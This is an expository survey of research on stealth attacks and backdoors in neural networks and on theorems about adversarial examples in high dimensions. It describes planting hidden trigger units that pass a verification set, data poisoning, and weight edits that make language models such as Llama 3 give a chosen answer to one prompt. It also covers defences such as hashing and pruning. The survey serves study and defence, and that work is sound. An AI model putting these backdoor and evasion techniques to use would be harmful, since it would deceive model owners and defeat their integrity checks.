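On average only about 9 of the 128 features were non-zero for a given picture, so the relevant dimension was much closer to 9 than to 128. Since 2⁹ is only 512, the 2020 bound gives no guarantee for 1,000 verification pictures, but the attack still worked in about two-thirds of the 20 attempts. With so few attempts, all on one network, the result is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 40% to 85%.

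The second set of experiments used MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, with a small network of 200 features and a verification set of 2,475 digits. Adding a malicious unit succeeded in all 20 attempts. Replacing an existing unit with a malicious one, which leaves the network's size unchanged, succeeded in 17 of 20. The triggers were noticeably different from the original digits this time, though still recognisable.

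The researchers also tested the role of dimension. In the first round, the trigger's features could vary in 109 to 128 directions. When they cut this to between 32 and 39, the successes fell to 10 of 20 with an added unit and 8 of 20 with a replaced one. The lower dimension itself made the attack harder, as the theory predicts. Imprecise triggers can't explain the fall, because triggers usually came within 5% of the intended features in the smaller space, while they had missed by 18% to 44% in the larger one.

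The theory also predicts that a larger δ helps the attacker. Doubling δ from 1/3 to 2/3 brought the number of successes back up to 20 and 17. For 35 directions and a perfectly precise trigger, this change raises the formula's guaranteed chance of success from zero to about 86%.

Tyukin and colleagues acknowledge that their bounds can be very conservative. I would go further for the attacks on digits, because the theorems show why such attacks are possible but don't explain why these worked every time. In the first of the 20 successful attacks, the bound allows each verification input a 16% chance of spoiling the attack, so it guarantees nothing once there are seven inputs, and there were 2,475. Concentrational collapse doesn't account for the successes either. All but one of the triggers missed by at least 20%, and at that level the guaranteed chance of success in the better column of the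 table is 15% or less, even with 200 features.

Replacing a unit works only if the network can do without the old one, and Tyukin and colleagues found that large networks often can. In the CIFAR-10 network, 85 of the 128 units in the attacked layers could be removed individually without changing any classification on the verification set. For the digits, they trained 100 networks at each of five widths. Removing one little-used unit changed no classifications on the verification set in over 90% of the networks with 400 units in the attacked layer, and in over 60% of those with only 10.

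These networks were small even by 2021 standards. The results show that the attack is practical on them, but give little indication of how often it would succeed on a large modern image model.

### How it differs from poisoning the training data

Security researchers had studied hidden triggers before 2020, mostly those planted through data poisoning. An attacker slips doctored examples into the training data, such as pictures with a small added pattern and a false label, and the network learns to link the pattern to that label. Researchers usually call the resulting hidden behaviour a backdoor.

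A poisoner doesn't have to modify the network directly, but needs somebody to train it on the doctored data. Training also changes the network's behaviour in ways the poisoner can't fully control, so researchers usually count the attack as a success if accuracy on ordinary inputs stays within some margin. A stealth attack needs no training or training data, and with a ReLU unit it doesn't change accuracy on the verification set at all. But a poisoned network typically responds to the poisoner's pattern on any picture, while the stealth attacks described here respond only to one chosen input and its close neighbours.

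Poisoning can also be hard to notice because it may take very few examples. *Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?* (2026) analyses a mathematical model of a network that learns its own features. In this model, when the poisoned share of the data is small, the effect depends on that share multiplied by the fourth power of the trigger's strength. Doubling the trigger's strength therefore gives the same effect with one-sixteenth as many poisoned examples.

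### Language models

*Stealth edits to large language models* (Sutton, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) extended the theory from images to text. It treats repair and attack as the same operation, an edit to a few of the model's weights that sets its answer to one prompt and should not change its answers to any others.

They proved that the intrinsic dimension of the model's features limits how often other prompts set off the edit. They measure this dimension by taking random pairs of prompts and finding how often the features of one fail to separate from those of the other. The measure is scaled so that points spread evenly through an n-dimensional ball have intrinsic dimension n. For features with intrinsic dimension n, the probability that a random prompt sets off the edit is at most 2^(−(1+n)/2). When n is 40, this limit is about one in 1.5 million.

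In experiments on three openly available models, including the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3, the intrinsic dimension was usually much lower than the number of features. Edits were more selective in layers where it was higher. In the middle and later layers, virtually no other prompt in the test collections triggered a given edit.

A layer's width is a poor guide to its vulnerability, because vulnerability depends on intrinsic dimension, which depends on what the model learned in training. Sutton and colleagues therefore suggest that training might be a way to influence this dimension. But a developer who lowered it to keep attackers out would also make the model harder to correct, since corrections depend on it too.

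Some of the same researchers have since used the idea to protect models. *Staining and locking computer vision models without retraining* (Sutton, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) describes how to plant a unit meant to respond only to a secret input. The owner can use it to prove that a copied model is theirs, or to make the model perform badly unless a secret patch appears in the corner of each picture. The paper also proves limits on how often ordinary inputs could set off the unit by accident.

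### Defences

The simplest defence is for the owner to compute a hash of the model, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters even one weight, and compare it with the hash of a copy known to be clean. Tyukin and colleagues recommend this check, which doesn't depend on the geometry and should catch any later change to the weights, however well the altered model performs on the verification set. It can't help if an insider altered the model before the owner computed the first hash, or if the model's supplier is the attacker.

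In those cases the owner has no clean copy and has to look for signs of tampering in the model itself. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues, 2026) proves, under a standard computational hardness assumption, that a supplier can plant a backdoor in an image classifier that no efficient algorithm can detect from the weights. However, the altered classifiers lost between 1.5 and 8.5 percentage points of accuracy. Other attacks are easier to find. *Quiet Triggers, Loud Footprints* (2026) compares the traces left by many kinds of backdoor and finds that attacks designed to hide in the feature space work less reliably and still leave visible traces elsewhere.

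The remaining proposals are meant to make the attack harder to carry out. Tyukin and colleagues suggest removing units that the network doesn't need (pruning) and replacing wide layers with a larger number of narrow ones. Pruning leaves fewer spare units to replace, and both measures reduce the dimension. They did not test either as a defence, and their results suggest limits. Cutting the number of directions halved the attack's success rate on digits, but the attacker fully restored it by moving the trigger further from the ordinary image. Most networks with only 10 units in the attacked layer could still lose one without any change in their verification answers. These measures would probably force attackers to use more conspicuous triggers, which would help if someone inspects the inputs.

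They also propose making triggers harder to compute, and concede that known techniques for doing so don't always stop an attacker.

### What a stealth attack says about the original network

The title of the 2021 paper calls stealth attacks inevitable, but this is not further evidence that adversarial examples are inevitable. The theorems make no assumption about how the original network classifies anything. They concern only the positions of the trigger and the verification inputs in the feature space, and the added unit alone changes the network's output on the trigger.

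A program that computes features from a picture but ignores them and always answers "cat" has no adversarial examples in the sense of changed predictions. An attacker could still add a unit that makes it answer "dog" on one trigger without changing its answers on the owner's verification set. The same goes for a useful classifier whose decision boundary lies far from all the data.

In the experiments on digits, Tyukin and colleagues tested the 20 triggers on the networks as they were before the attack. In 14 cases, the unaltered network gave the trigger the same label as the ordinary image it was modelled on, so the trigger was not an adversarial example until the attack changed the network. In the other 6, the labels already differed, so those triggers may have been adversarial examples before the attack, although the changes to the digits were large enough to see.

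A stealth attack can therefore create an adversarial example. If the trigger closely resembles an ordinary picture, the altered network gives two nearly identical pictures different labels, and inputs close enough to the trigger will also activate the unit. Showing that an unaltered network must have such weaknesses requires a different argument, about where its decision boundary lies relative to the data.

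## The case that high dimension makes every classifier vulnerable

Researchers have proposed many defences against adversarial examples, and others have usually broken them soon afterwards. In 2018, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner defeated a group of defences that had been accepted at ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. Shafahi and colleagues give this record as their reason for asking whether any defence could succeed. If a theorem proved that every classifier is vulnerable, no design or training method could remove the vulnerability.

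Five groups published theorems of this kind in 2018, and Tyukin and colleagues added another in 2020. All of them conclude that, for most inputs, a small change is enough to change the classifier's answer. But the theorems rest on different assumptions about the data and the classifier, so they support different senses of "inevitable".

### A class that fills a ball

The simplest argument needs only the fact that nearly all of a high-dimensional ball lies just under its surface. Tyukin and colleagues consider one class, A, that makes up a share P(A) of all inputs, and a ball of radius r in the feature space. They assume that:

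- at least a share ν of class A lies inside the ball and gets the answer A;
- inside the ball, the density of class A is nowhere more than C times what it would be if the class filled the ball evenly;
- within a distance Δ of every point on the ball's surface, there is a point to which the classifier gives some other answer.

Now shrink the ball to radius r − ε. The smaller ball has (1 − ε/r)ⁿ of the original volume, so it holds at most C(1 − ε/r)ⁿ of class A. At least ν − C(1 − ε/r)ⁿ of the class therefore gets the answer A and lies within ε of the surface. From any of these points, an attacker can move straight out to the surface, a step of at most ε, and from there to a point with a different answer, a step of at most Δ. So a random input has an adversarial example within ε + Δ with probability at least

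P(A) · (ν − C(1 − ε/r)ⁿ).

Suppose the class fills the ball evenly and the classifier labels all of it correctly, so that ν and C are both 1, and let ε be 1% of the radius. At least 63% of the class is then vulnerable in 100 dimensions, and at least 99.99% in 1,000. Clumps in the data weaken the guarantee. If the density reaches 1,000 times the even density, the formula gives no guarantee below 688 dimensions, but in 1,000 dimensions at least 95.7% of the class is still vulnerable.

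The assumption about the surface already contains most of this conclusion. In high dimension nearly the whole class lies just under the surface, so if every surface point is within Δ of a different answer, nearly every point in the class is within Δ + ε of one. High dimension only ensures that ε, the extra step to the surface, can be tiny. The theorem puts no limit on Δ, and if Δ is large, the "adversarial example" may be a completely different picture.

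The surface assumption can exclude even a flat decision boundary. If the boundary is a plane that just touches the ball, the surface point on the opposite side is 2r from the plane, so the assumption holds only if Δ is at least 2r, the full width of the ball. Nearly every point of the class is about r from the plane, because its direction from the centre is almost perpendicular to the shortest line from the centre to the plane. Changes much smaller than r therefore move almost no points across the boundary, even though the dimension is high.

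For Δ to be small, other answers must surround the ball. Tyukin and colleagues point out that this happens if the classifier stops answering A as soon as an input leaves the ball. A classifier with such a tight boundary around the class is vulnerable, but the theorem doesn't show that every classifier must have one. The distances may also be between features, in which case a short step need not correspond to a faint change in the picture.

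Tyukin and colleagues conclude that a robust system needs either localised data or a low-dimensional feature space. Their own assumptions also allow a third possibility, a decision boundary that stays well away from most of the ball's surface.

### Classes spread over a sphere or a cube

Shafahi and colleagues don't need the surface assumption. They assume only that the classifier assigns the class under attack to at most half of the space. At most one class can violate this, since two classes can't both cover more than half. Concentration of measure then implies that, in high dimension, almost every point is close to one that the classifier doesn't assign to the attacked class.

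They begin with data on a sphere of radius 1. Let V be the peak density of class c, as a multiple of the density of points spread evenly over the sphere. Points that get an answer other than c cover at least half of the sphere, so the isoperimetric inequality limits how much of it can lie more than ε away from all of them. Only a member of the class in this remote region is safe, meaning that the classifier labels it correctly and no change of size ε alters that. As the density is at most V times the even density,

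share of the class that is safe ≤ V · √(π/8) · exp(−(n − 1)ε²/2).

In 10,000 dimensions with ε = 0.1, at most 1.2% of the class is safe even if V is as large as 10²⁰. This limit on V is stricter than it looks, because a round patch covering one part in 10²⁰ of such a sphere still reaches about 85 degrees from its centre in every direction. A class at the limit can therefore be spread over almost a hemisphere.

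Images don't lie on a sphere, so Shafahi and colleagues proved a similar theorem for the cube of all pictures with n values between 0 and 1. No simple shape plays the part of the half-sphere here. Instead, they use a smooth map that turns normally distributed points into points spread evenly through the cube and shortens every distance by a factor of at least √(2π). This lets them carry over an isoperimetric inequality for the normal distribution, in which the half-space is the set that grows least. If U is the peak density of the class, where random noise has density 1 everywhere, then

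share of the class that is safe ≤ U · exp(−πε²)/(2πε).

(The published formula has 2π in the exponent, but the inequality behind it gives π.)

For ε = 1 and U = 1, the right-hand side is 0.0069, so at least 99.3% of the class is either misclassified or within distance 1 of a point the classifier labels differently. A colour picture of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 values, and two random points in a cube of that dimension are typically about 23 apart, so the attacker needs less than a twentieth of that distance. Spread evenly over the picture, a change of length 1 moves each value by between four and five of the 255 steps. The formula does not contain the dimension, so the same length is enough for a photograph with 150,528 values, where random points are typically about 158 apart.

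This is easy to see in a classifier that uses only one pixel value and answers "cat" if that value is above 0.5. An attacker never has to move that value by more than about 0.5, however many other values the picture has. The theorem extends this to decision boundaries of any shape, though the change needed is somewhat larger.

The same example shows why the theorem is weak when the attacker can change each value only by a limited amount, as in many experiments. Against the one-pixel classifier, the attacker must change one value by 0.25 on average, a quarter of the range from black to white. Adding dimensions doesn't help the attacker, because the classifier ignores them. Shafahi and colleagues confirm that no theorem of this kind on the cube can be much stronger. They do have a much stronger theorem for attackers who can change only a few values, but by any amount. At most a fraction 2U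 · exp(−k²/n) of the class is safe from a change to k values. With U = 1 and n = 3,072, less than 1% of the class is safe from an attacker who can change 128 values, or about 4% of them.

U = 1 describes random noise, and the strength of the result depends on how fast U grows for more orderly pictures. With 3,072 values and U = 10¹⁰⁰, less than 1% of the class is safe from a change of length 8.6, which is visible but still well below 23. But if a class fills only the lower half of the brightness range in every value, U is 2³⁰⁷², and the length at which the formula covers 99% of the class rises to about 26, which is too large to be of interest. Critics of these theorems argue that real images are far more localised than in this example.

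A weaker guarantee, that at least one picture in the class has an adversarial example within ε, requires only that the pictures which can occur in the class fill more than ½ · exp(−πε²) of the cube. For ε = 10, this is about one part in 10¹³⁷. That is still a demanding requirement in 3,072 dimensions, where a cube with sides of 0.9 would fall just short of it.

These theorems support the strongest sense of "inevitable", because Shafahi and colleagues compare the classifier's answer with the true class of the original picture. A classifier that may answer "don't know" could avoid wrong answers by leaving most of the cube unlabelled. But an attacker could still push pictures into the "don't know" region, which would make the classifier less useful. Shafahi and colleagues end by calling the question in their title ill-posed, because the limits on robustness depend on the data, the attacker's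 strength and the measure of distance.

### A few errors, close to everything

Other theorems start from the set of inputs that the classifier gets wrong and bound the distance from a typical input to that set. They use the error-region definition, so they can hold even when the true classes are far apart.

Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018), in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, invented a task simple enough to analyse exactly. The classifier has to decide whether a point in 500 dimensions lies on a sphere of radius 1 or on a sphere of radius 1.3 with the same centre. They trained a network with two hidden layers on 50 million such points, and it then made no mistakes on 20 million new ones. Next they attacked it, moving each point only along its own sphere so that the true answer stayed the same. Starting from random points on the inner sphere,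 the attack found errors at an average distance of 0.18. By comparison, the two closest of 10,000 random points on that sphere were 1.25 apart.

A simpler network shows how such rare errors can be so close to a typical point. After a rotation, it computes a weighted sum of the squares of the 500 coordinates and classifies the point as "outer" if the sum is above 1. It classifies every point correctly if and only if every weight lies between 0.59 and 1. After training on a million points, 325 of the 500 weights were outside this range, but Gilmer and colleagues estimated the network's error rate at about 10⁻²⁰. A random point has a little of its length in every direction, so the errors in the weights average out. An attacker can shift the point towards the directions with the worst weights, so that the errors no longer average out.

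Gilmer and colleagues proved a theorem for this task that covers every possible classifier. If a classifier's error rate on the inner sphere is p, the average distance from a point on that sphere to the nearest error is at most about z/√n, where n is the dimension and z is the number of standard deviations above the mean that a normally distributed quantity exceeds with probability p. In 500 dimensions, an error rate of 1% gives z = 2.33 and a bound of 0.10. An error rate of one in ten million gives z = 5.2 and a bound of 0.23, so making errors 100,000 times rarer only slightly more than doubles the bound.

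The reason is again isoperimetric. The errors are farthest from everything else if they form a round cap at one pole, but even a cap with 1% of the area has its edge close to the equator, where most points are. Gilmer and colleagues trained 60 networks of three designs on this task, with training sets of different sizes, and the distances they measured were all close to the maximum for the network's error rate. An eight-layer network with 29 million parameters was no more robust for its error rate than the simple one with the squares.

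With unlimited training data, the network that sums squares learned to classify every point correctly, which left no adversarial examples on either sphere. (Some would remain under the prediction-change definition, since even an ideal boundary halfway between the spheres is only 0.15 from every input.) But when Gilmer and colleagues started the network with correct weights and continued training, errors appeared within 1,000 steps, even as the average loss kept improving.

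Gilmer and colleagues saw early signs that errors and distances are less tightly linked in real images than on spheres, and Zhao thinks the sphere bound probably doesn't explain practical adversarial examples by itself. But *The Curse of Concentration in Robust Learning* (Mahloujifar, Diochnos and Mahmoody, 2018) extended the argument beyond spheres to every distribution with concentration of measure.

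The concentration function α(b) of a distribution is the largest share of its probability that can lie more than b away from a set holding at least half of it. If a classifier's error rate is greater than α(b), then more than half of the inputs lie within b of an error. Otherwise, at least half of the inputs would be more than b from every error. The errors would then all lie more than b from a set holding at least half of the probability, so their probability could be at most α(b), but the error rate is greater than that. All but at most α(b′) of the inputs lie within b + b′ of an error.

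If inputs lie on a sphere of radius 1 in 10,000 dimensions and a classifier is wrong on 1% of them, this argument implies that 99% of inputs are within 0.058 of an error. If the classifier is wrong on one input in a million, the distance is 0.080. A classifier can avoid this only if its errors become exponentially rare as the dimension grows.

Mahloujifar and colleagues list many distributions to which this applies, including the sphere, the normal distribution, the evenly filled ball and cube, random permutations, and all product distributions if the attack is measured by the number of coordinates it changes. If a classifier has a 1% error rate on a product distribution with 10,000 coordinates, changing 304 coordinates is enough to turn 99% of inputs into errors. Each coordinate can have any distribution, but the coordinates must be independent, and neighbouring pixels are not.

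A training set of m random examples is a point in a product space, with one coordinate per example, so the theorem also covers data poisoning for any learning method that always produces the same classifier from the same data. If such a method has a 1% chance of getting a particular input wrong after training on a million examples, an attacker can raise that chance to 99% by replacing about 3,035 of them with other correctly labeled examples.

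These proofs show that a nearby error exists, but an attacker also has to find it. Shafahi and colleagues note that a classifier might be safe in practice if this is computationally hard. Etesami, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2019), in *Computational Concentration of Measure*, ruled this out for product distributions. Their algorithm goes through the coordinates in order and changes those that strongly influence the chance of ending in an error. It needs a way to draw random inputs and to check whether an input is an error. Its running time grows polynomially with the dimension and the rarity of errors, and the number of coordinates it changes is within a constant factor of the best possible. The search has to be adaptive, since Etesami and colleagues also proved that methods that choose all their test points in advance can take exponentially long.

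### Images from a smooth generator

Real images are neither random noise nor points on a sphere, but a neural network called a generator can turn a list of random numbers into a realistic image. Fawzi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018), in *Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier*, assumed that images arise in this way from d independent, normally distributed numbers. They also assumed that the generator is smooth, which in the simplest version means that moving the list of numbers by a distance t moves the image by at most L·t, where L is a constant.

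The argument takes place in the space of lists, where the normal distribution guarantees concentration. Any classifier of images also divides up the lists, according to the answer it gives to the image that each list produces. If no answer covers more than half of the images, nearly every list is a short step from a list with a different answer. The generator's smoothness turns this into a short step between images:

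share of images within η of a different answer ≥ 1 − √(π/2) · exp(−(η/L)²/2).

For η = 2L, this is 83%. To judge whether a change of 2L is small, Fawzi and colleagues scale the images so that their average length equals that of the lists of random numbers, about √d. If L is 1, the change is 20% of an image's length for d = 100 and 2% for d = 10,000. The dimension that matters here is therefore d, the number of random numbers used to generate each image, which may be far smaller than the number of pixels.

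Having more classes helps the attacker. With two equally common classes, at least 68% of images are within L of an image in a different class. With ten, the guarantee rises to 89%, and with a thousand to 98%. The guarantee is exact if the classifier's boundary is flat in the space of lists and the generator stretches distances by exactly L. Boundaries that cut this space into many separate pieces, like a chessboard, are much easier to attack.

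Fawzi and colleagues also prove that the same change can fool two classifiers. If two classifiers are each wrong on at most 1% of images, and each answer covers slightly less than half of the images, then for at least 79% of images a single change of length 2L alters both answers. This may be why an attack on one network often works on another.

Because the theorem covers any classifier, it also covers human vision. If images come from a smooth generator that takes many random numbers as input, then small changes must alter people's answers too. Fawzi and colleagues accept that if people really are robust to small changes, natural images can't come from a generator that is both very smooth and very high-dimensional. The generators they tested take 100 random numbers, and for these the theorem doesn't contradict human robustness, because its bounds allow the changes to be fairly large. Existing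 networks fail at much smaller changes.

The changed image in this theorem is also a natural image, meaning one that the generator could produce. An attacker who can also use unnatural images can do better against most classifiers, but not necessarily by much against the best ones. Any classifier can be modified to find the natural image nearest to its input and return the original classifier's label for that image. The modified classifier is just as accurate on natural images, and an attacker who can use any image must still change the input by at least half the distance that an attacker limited to natural images would need.

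### One condition for all these cases

*Limitations of Adversarial Robustness* (Dohmatob, 2018) unified most of these results under a single condition, Talagrand's transportation inequality. A class satisfies it with noise level σ if its distribution can be turned into any other by moving probability a root-mean-square distance of at most σ√(2D), where D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two distributions differ.

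A normally distributed class satisfies the condition if its standard deviation is at most σ in every direction. So do points spread evenly over a sphere, with a σ of about the radius divided by √n. A smooth map with constant L preserves the condition and multiplies σ by at most L, which brings in the cube and the smooth generators. Dohmatob proves that if a classifier makes any errors on such a class, the critical length is

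σ · √(2 ln(1/error rate)).

Beyond this critical length, the share of the class that withstands the attack falls as fast as the tail of a normal distribution. At twice the critical length, that share is at most the original error rate. For a classifier that is wrong on 1% of the class, the critical length is 3.0σ, and at most 1% of the class withstands an attack of length 6.1σ. By comparison, two members of the class are typically 78σ apart if the class varies by σ in each of 3,072 directions.

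Dohmatob also states the result for an attacker with a limit on how much each value can change, and divides the critical length by √n. That can't hold for every classifier, as a version of the one-pixel classifier shows. Suppose the class has standard deviation σ in every direction, and the classifier is wrong only when one particular value is more than 2.33σ above its average, which happens 1% of the time. A typical input then needs a change of about 2.33σ in that value, no matter how many others the attacker also changes. The average change per value does shrink in proportion to 1/√n if the attacker spreads the length evenly over all the values.

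For some data, an attack can succeed without changing any feature by more than a small amount. Dohmatob gives an example from Tsipras and co-workers in which one feature matches the class 70% of the time and thousands of others each carry a very faint signal. A classifier can reach almost perfect accuracy by averaging the faint signals, but an attacker can shift each one slightly so that they look exactly as they would in the other class. After that, only the 70% feature favors the correct class, and any classifier with 99% accuracy on unaltered data is right at most 2.3% of the time. It is debatable whether the classifier is at fault, since the altered input resembles the other class in nearly every feature.

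The noise level σ also involves an implicit assumption about how the input values are correlated, because it has to cover the direction in which the class varies most. Suppose a picture has 3,072 values that vary independently, each with a standard deviation of 0.1. Then σ is 0.1, and the critical length for a 1% error rate is 0.30. If all the values instead rise and fall together by the same amount, still with a standard deviation of 0.1, σ is 5.5 and the critical length is 17.

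The strongest case for inevitability starts from the fact that every classifier in use makes errors. Better accuracy gives little protection, since cutting the error rate from one in a hundred to one in a million raises Dohmatob's critical length only from 3.0σ to 5.3σ. A developer would have to eliminate errors almost completely or rely on the data not being concentrated in the way the theorems require.

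Higham, who co-wrote the theorem about the ball, treats such results partly as a guide to design in *Can We Rely on AI?* (2023). A designer who wants a robust system must make at least one of the assumptions false, for example by reducing the intrinsic dimension of the data inside the network. Higham also warns legislators that requirements for "robustness" may be mathematically unachievable unless the law defines the word. The table lists the assumptions that a designer would have to break. In it, z is the number of standard deviations defined above for the concentric spheres.

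| Theorem | Assumption about the data | Assumption about the classifier | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tyukin and colleagues | A share ν of the class lies in a ball of radius r, with density at most C times the even density | It labels that share correctly, and gives other answers within Δ of every point on the ball's surface | At least ν − C(1 − ε/r)ⁿ of the class is within ε + Δ of a different answer |
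| Shafahi and colleagues, sphere | Density at most V times the even density | It gives the class's answer on at most half of the sphere | At most V · √(π/8) · exp(−(n − 1)ε²/2) of the class is safe from changes of size ε |
| Shafahi and colleagues, cube | Density at most U | It gives the class's answer on at most half of the cube | At most U · exp(−πε²)/(2πε) of the class is safe from changes of length ε |
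| Gilmer and colleagues | Spread evenly over a sphere of radius 1 | It makes some errors | The nearest error is on average at most about z/√n away |
| Mahloujifar and colleagues | Any distribution with concentration function α | Its error rate is greater than α(b) | All but α(b′) of inputs are within b + b′ of an error |
| Fawzi and colleagues | Images come from normally distributed numbers through a generator with smoothness constant L | No answer covers more than half of the images | All but √(π/2) · exp(−(η/L)²/2) of images are within η of a different answer |
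| Dohmatob | The class satisfies Talagrand's inequality with noise level σ | It makes some errors on the class | At twice the length σ√(2 ln(1/error rate)), the share that withstands attack is no larger than the error rate |

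## The case that real data leave room for robust classifiers

The usual reply to the theorems about high dimension is that they are correct but don't describe real data. They assume that classes spread widely through the space, but a picture drawn at random from the cube of all possible pictures looks like television static, not like a photograph. If natural images occupy only tiny regions of the cube, and the regions for different classes are far enough apart, a classifier can leave a wide margin around each region.

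Pal, Sulam and Vidal (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable*, turned this reply into two theorems. They proved that a robust classifier can exist only if at least one class is packed into a very small volume, and they gave a condition under which one does exist. They started from an apparent conflict between theorems that seem to rule out every defence and two observations: people easily recognise slightly altered pictures, and some networks come with proofs of robustness on standard image sets.

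### Why robustness needs localised data

A distribution in n dimensions is localised if nearly all of its probability lies in a region whose volume shrinks exponentially with n. Pal and colleagues require all but a fraction δ of the probability to lie in a region of volume at most C · exp(−nε), where C is a constant. They call this property "concentrated", which is easy to confuse with concentration of measure. The uniform distribution on a ball has concentration of measure but is not localised.

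The inputs are points in a ball of radius 1, and the attacker may move an input by up to ε. A classifier's robust error is the share of inputs that the attacker can move to a point where the classifier's answer differs from the original input's label.

Take one class and let A be the region where the classifier gives that class's answer. A member of the class is safe only if it lies in the core of A, meaning the points of A that are at least ε from its edge. The Brunn–Minkowski inequality, a close relative of the isoperimetric inequality, limits the size of this core. Whatever the shape of A,

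volume of the core ≤ (1 − ε)ⁿ · volume of A ≤ exp(−nε) · volume of A.

As with the high-dimensional orange, almost all of A's volume lies near its boundary, whatever its shape. For ε = 0.1 and 3,072 dimensions, the core is at most about one part in 10¹⁴⁰ of A's volume. If the robust error is δ, at least one class must have all but δ of its probability in such a core. If there are K equally common classes, every class must have all but Kδ of its probability in one. With ten classes and a robust error of 5%, at least half of each class's probability must lie in such a core.

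The theorem implies less about the data than it seems to. Pal and colleagues assume that all inputs stay at least 0.1 away from the surface of the ball, so that no attack can move an input outside it. This assumption alone puts the inputs in a smaller ball with 0.9ⁿ of the volume, whatever the classifier does. The theorem adds something only when A is a very small part of the ball. Pal and colleagues acknowledge part of this problem. If 95% of the pictures show dogs, a program that always answers "dog" is quite robust, and its existence reveals little about how dogs are distributed.

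The conclusion can fail without the empty margin. Suppose one class consists of all pictures whose first pixel value is below 0.4, the other consists of all pictures whose first pixel value is above 0.6, and the remaining pixels can take any value. A classifier that compares the first value with 0.5 withstands every change of length less than 0.1, although each class fills 40% of the cube.

A change of length 0.1 is minute in a large picture, though. For longer changes, the cube theorem of Shafahi and colleagues implies a minimum peak density U for a robust class. If 95% of a class is to withstand changes of length ε, and the classifier assigns at most half of the cube to that class, U must be at least 0.95 · 2πε · exp(πε²). An attack that moves every value by 8 of the 255 grey steps has length 1.74 in a colour picture of 32 by 32 pixels, so U must be at least 140,000. In a photograph with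 150,528 values, the same attack has length 12.2, and U must be at least 10²⁰⁴. Both sides therefore agree that robustness against changes of a fixed size per pixel requires localised classes. They disagree about whether real images are localised enough, which has to be settled by measurement.

### Why localisation alone is not enough

Two classes can both be localised in the same small region. A classifier then can't tell them apart even without an attacker. Pal and colleagues therefore define a stronger condition, which adds separation. Each class k must have a region S_k such that:

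- all but a share δ of class k lies in S_k;
- at most a share γ of class k lies within 2ε of any other class's region.

Under this condition, some classifier has a robust error of at most δ + γ. The proof constructs one that assigns the label k to every point that is within ε of S_k and more than ε from all the other regions. If a member of class k lies in S_k and is more than 2ε from the other regions, moving it by up to ε leaves it within ε of S_k and more than ε from the others, so its assigned label doesn't change. The argument uses the separation between the regions, but not their volume or the number of dimensions. Localisation matters because classes that are not localised leave no room for this separation.

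No proof can replace 2ε with ε in general, although Pal and colleagues suspect that a better one could. If two classes each consist of a single picture and the pictures are 1.5ε apart, the attacker can move both to the midpoint, where any classifier gets at least one of them wrong.

One of their examples has a robust classifier on the sphere, where the theorem of Shafahi and colleagues seems to rule one out. The first class surrounds a point P, with every distance from P up to 0.1 equally likely. The second class is spread evenly over the rest of the sphere. The density of the first class has no upper limit near P, so V, the peak density in the sphere theorem, is infinite and the theorem gives no useful bound. A plane that cuts the sphere at distance 0.1 from P separates the classes perfectly. A step of 0.01 can then move 10% of the first class across the plane and, in 100 dimensions, practically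 none of the second.

The plane in this example is badly placed because it touches the first class. If it instead cuts the sphere at distance 0.8 from P, every member of the first class withstands a step of 0.5. In 100 dimensions, fewer than 1% of the second class fail to withstand the same step, because almost all of the sphere is near the equator. Concentration of measure helps the defender here by keeping the spread-out class far from the compact one.

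### Two thin classes in a cube

A small example shows what happens to the cube theorem when classes are thin. Suppose each picture has n values between 0 and 1. Every value in the top half is random noise. The bottom half is nearly plain grey, and its shade determines the class. Each value there is within 0.05 of 0.25 in the dark class and within 0.05 of 0.75 in the light class.

Each class spans the full range in n/2 directions and only a tenth of it in the other n/2, so its density is U = 10^(n/2). For a 32-by-32-pixel image, which has 3,072 values, U is 10¹⁵³⁶.

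A classifier can average the bottom half and label the picture "light" if the average is above 0.5. To fool it on any member of either class, an attacker must shift that average by at least 0.2, which takes a change of length at least 0.2 · √(n/2), or 7.8 for this picture. But when U is 1, a change of length 1 is enough against 99.3% of a class.

The cube theorem still holds, but its bound is too loose to be useful. For changes of length 7.8, it limits the safe share of the class to 10¹⁴⁵¹, when no share can exceed 1. The bound drops below 1 only at a length of about 33, whereas a typical picture in the example crosses the boundary after a change of 9.8. More pixels don't help the attacker. The shortest successful change grows with √n, to about 55 for a photograph with 150,528 values, so the per-pixel error stays the same.

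It matters that the classes are thin in many directions. In an example from Pal and colleagues, two slabs in a cube cross at right angles, each thin in one direction and unrestricted in all the others. If each slab has thickness e^(−α), their classifier has a robust error of at most e^(−α)/2 + 2ε. The slabs count as localised only if α is greater than n, so that their thickness shrinks exponentially with the dimension. But once the slabs are thin, making them thinner hardly changes the error. The classifier withstands small changes because most of each slab is far from the crossing, and the size of the changes it withstands doesn't grow with n.

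### A classifier for data near flat subspaces

The existence theorem gives no practical way to find the regions S_k. Pal and colleagues develop a method for the special case where each class lies close to its own low-dimensional flat subspace, such as a plane through the origin in a space of a thousand dimensions. Computer-vision researchers have long used this model, for example for photographs of a face under changing light, where weighted sums of a few photographs approximate the rest.

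The method approximates an input x by a weighted sum of a few training images. It keeps the sum of the weights' absolute values small and allows a small remainder. If x comes from one subspace, the images used to approximate it should mostly belong to the same class.

This problem has an equivalent geometric form. The points d whose inner product with every training picture s is between −1 and 1 form a many-sided solid, with two opposite faces for each picture. The classifier multiplies the input by a fixed number λ and finds the nearest point of the solid. That point lies on one or more faces, and the classifier chooses the label by a vote over the training pictures that correspond to those faces.

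The certificate follows from the shape of the solid. If an attacker changes the input but the nearest point stays on the same faces, the same training pictures determine the answer, so it can't change. The inputs that meet this condition form a region with flat sides, which can extend without limit in some directions. Most certified defences guarantee only that the answer stays the same within a ball around the input. Here an attacker may fail even with a very large change in some directions, but succeed with a much smaller change in another.

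Pal and colleagues compared their classifier with randomised smoothing, a standard certified defence that adds random noise to many copies of the input and takes a majority vote. They used 10,000 training digits from MNIST, each scaled to length 1. On 100 test digits, smoothing could certify fewer than 10% of answers once ε exceeded about 0.06. They then attacked the smoothed classifier with changes that stayed inside the flat-sided regions. Its accuracy fell below 10%, the level of random guessing, at around ε = 0.4, while the new classifier's accuracy stayed at about 97%.

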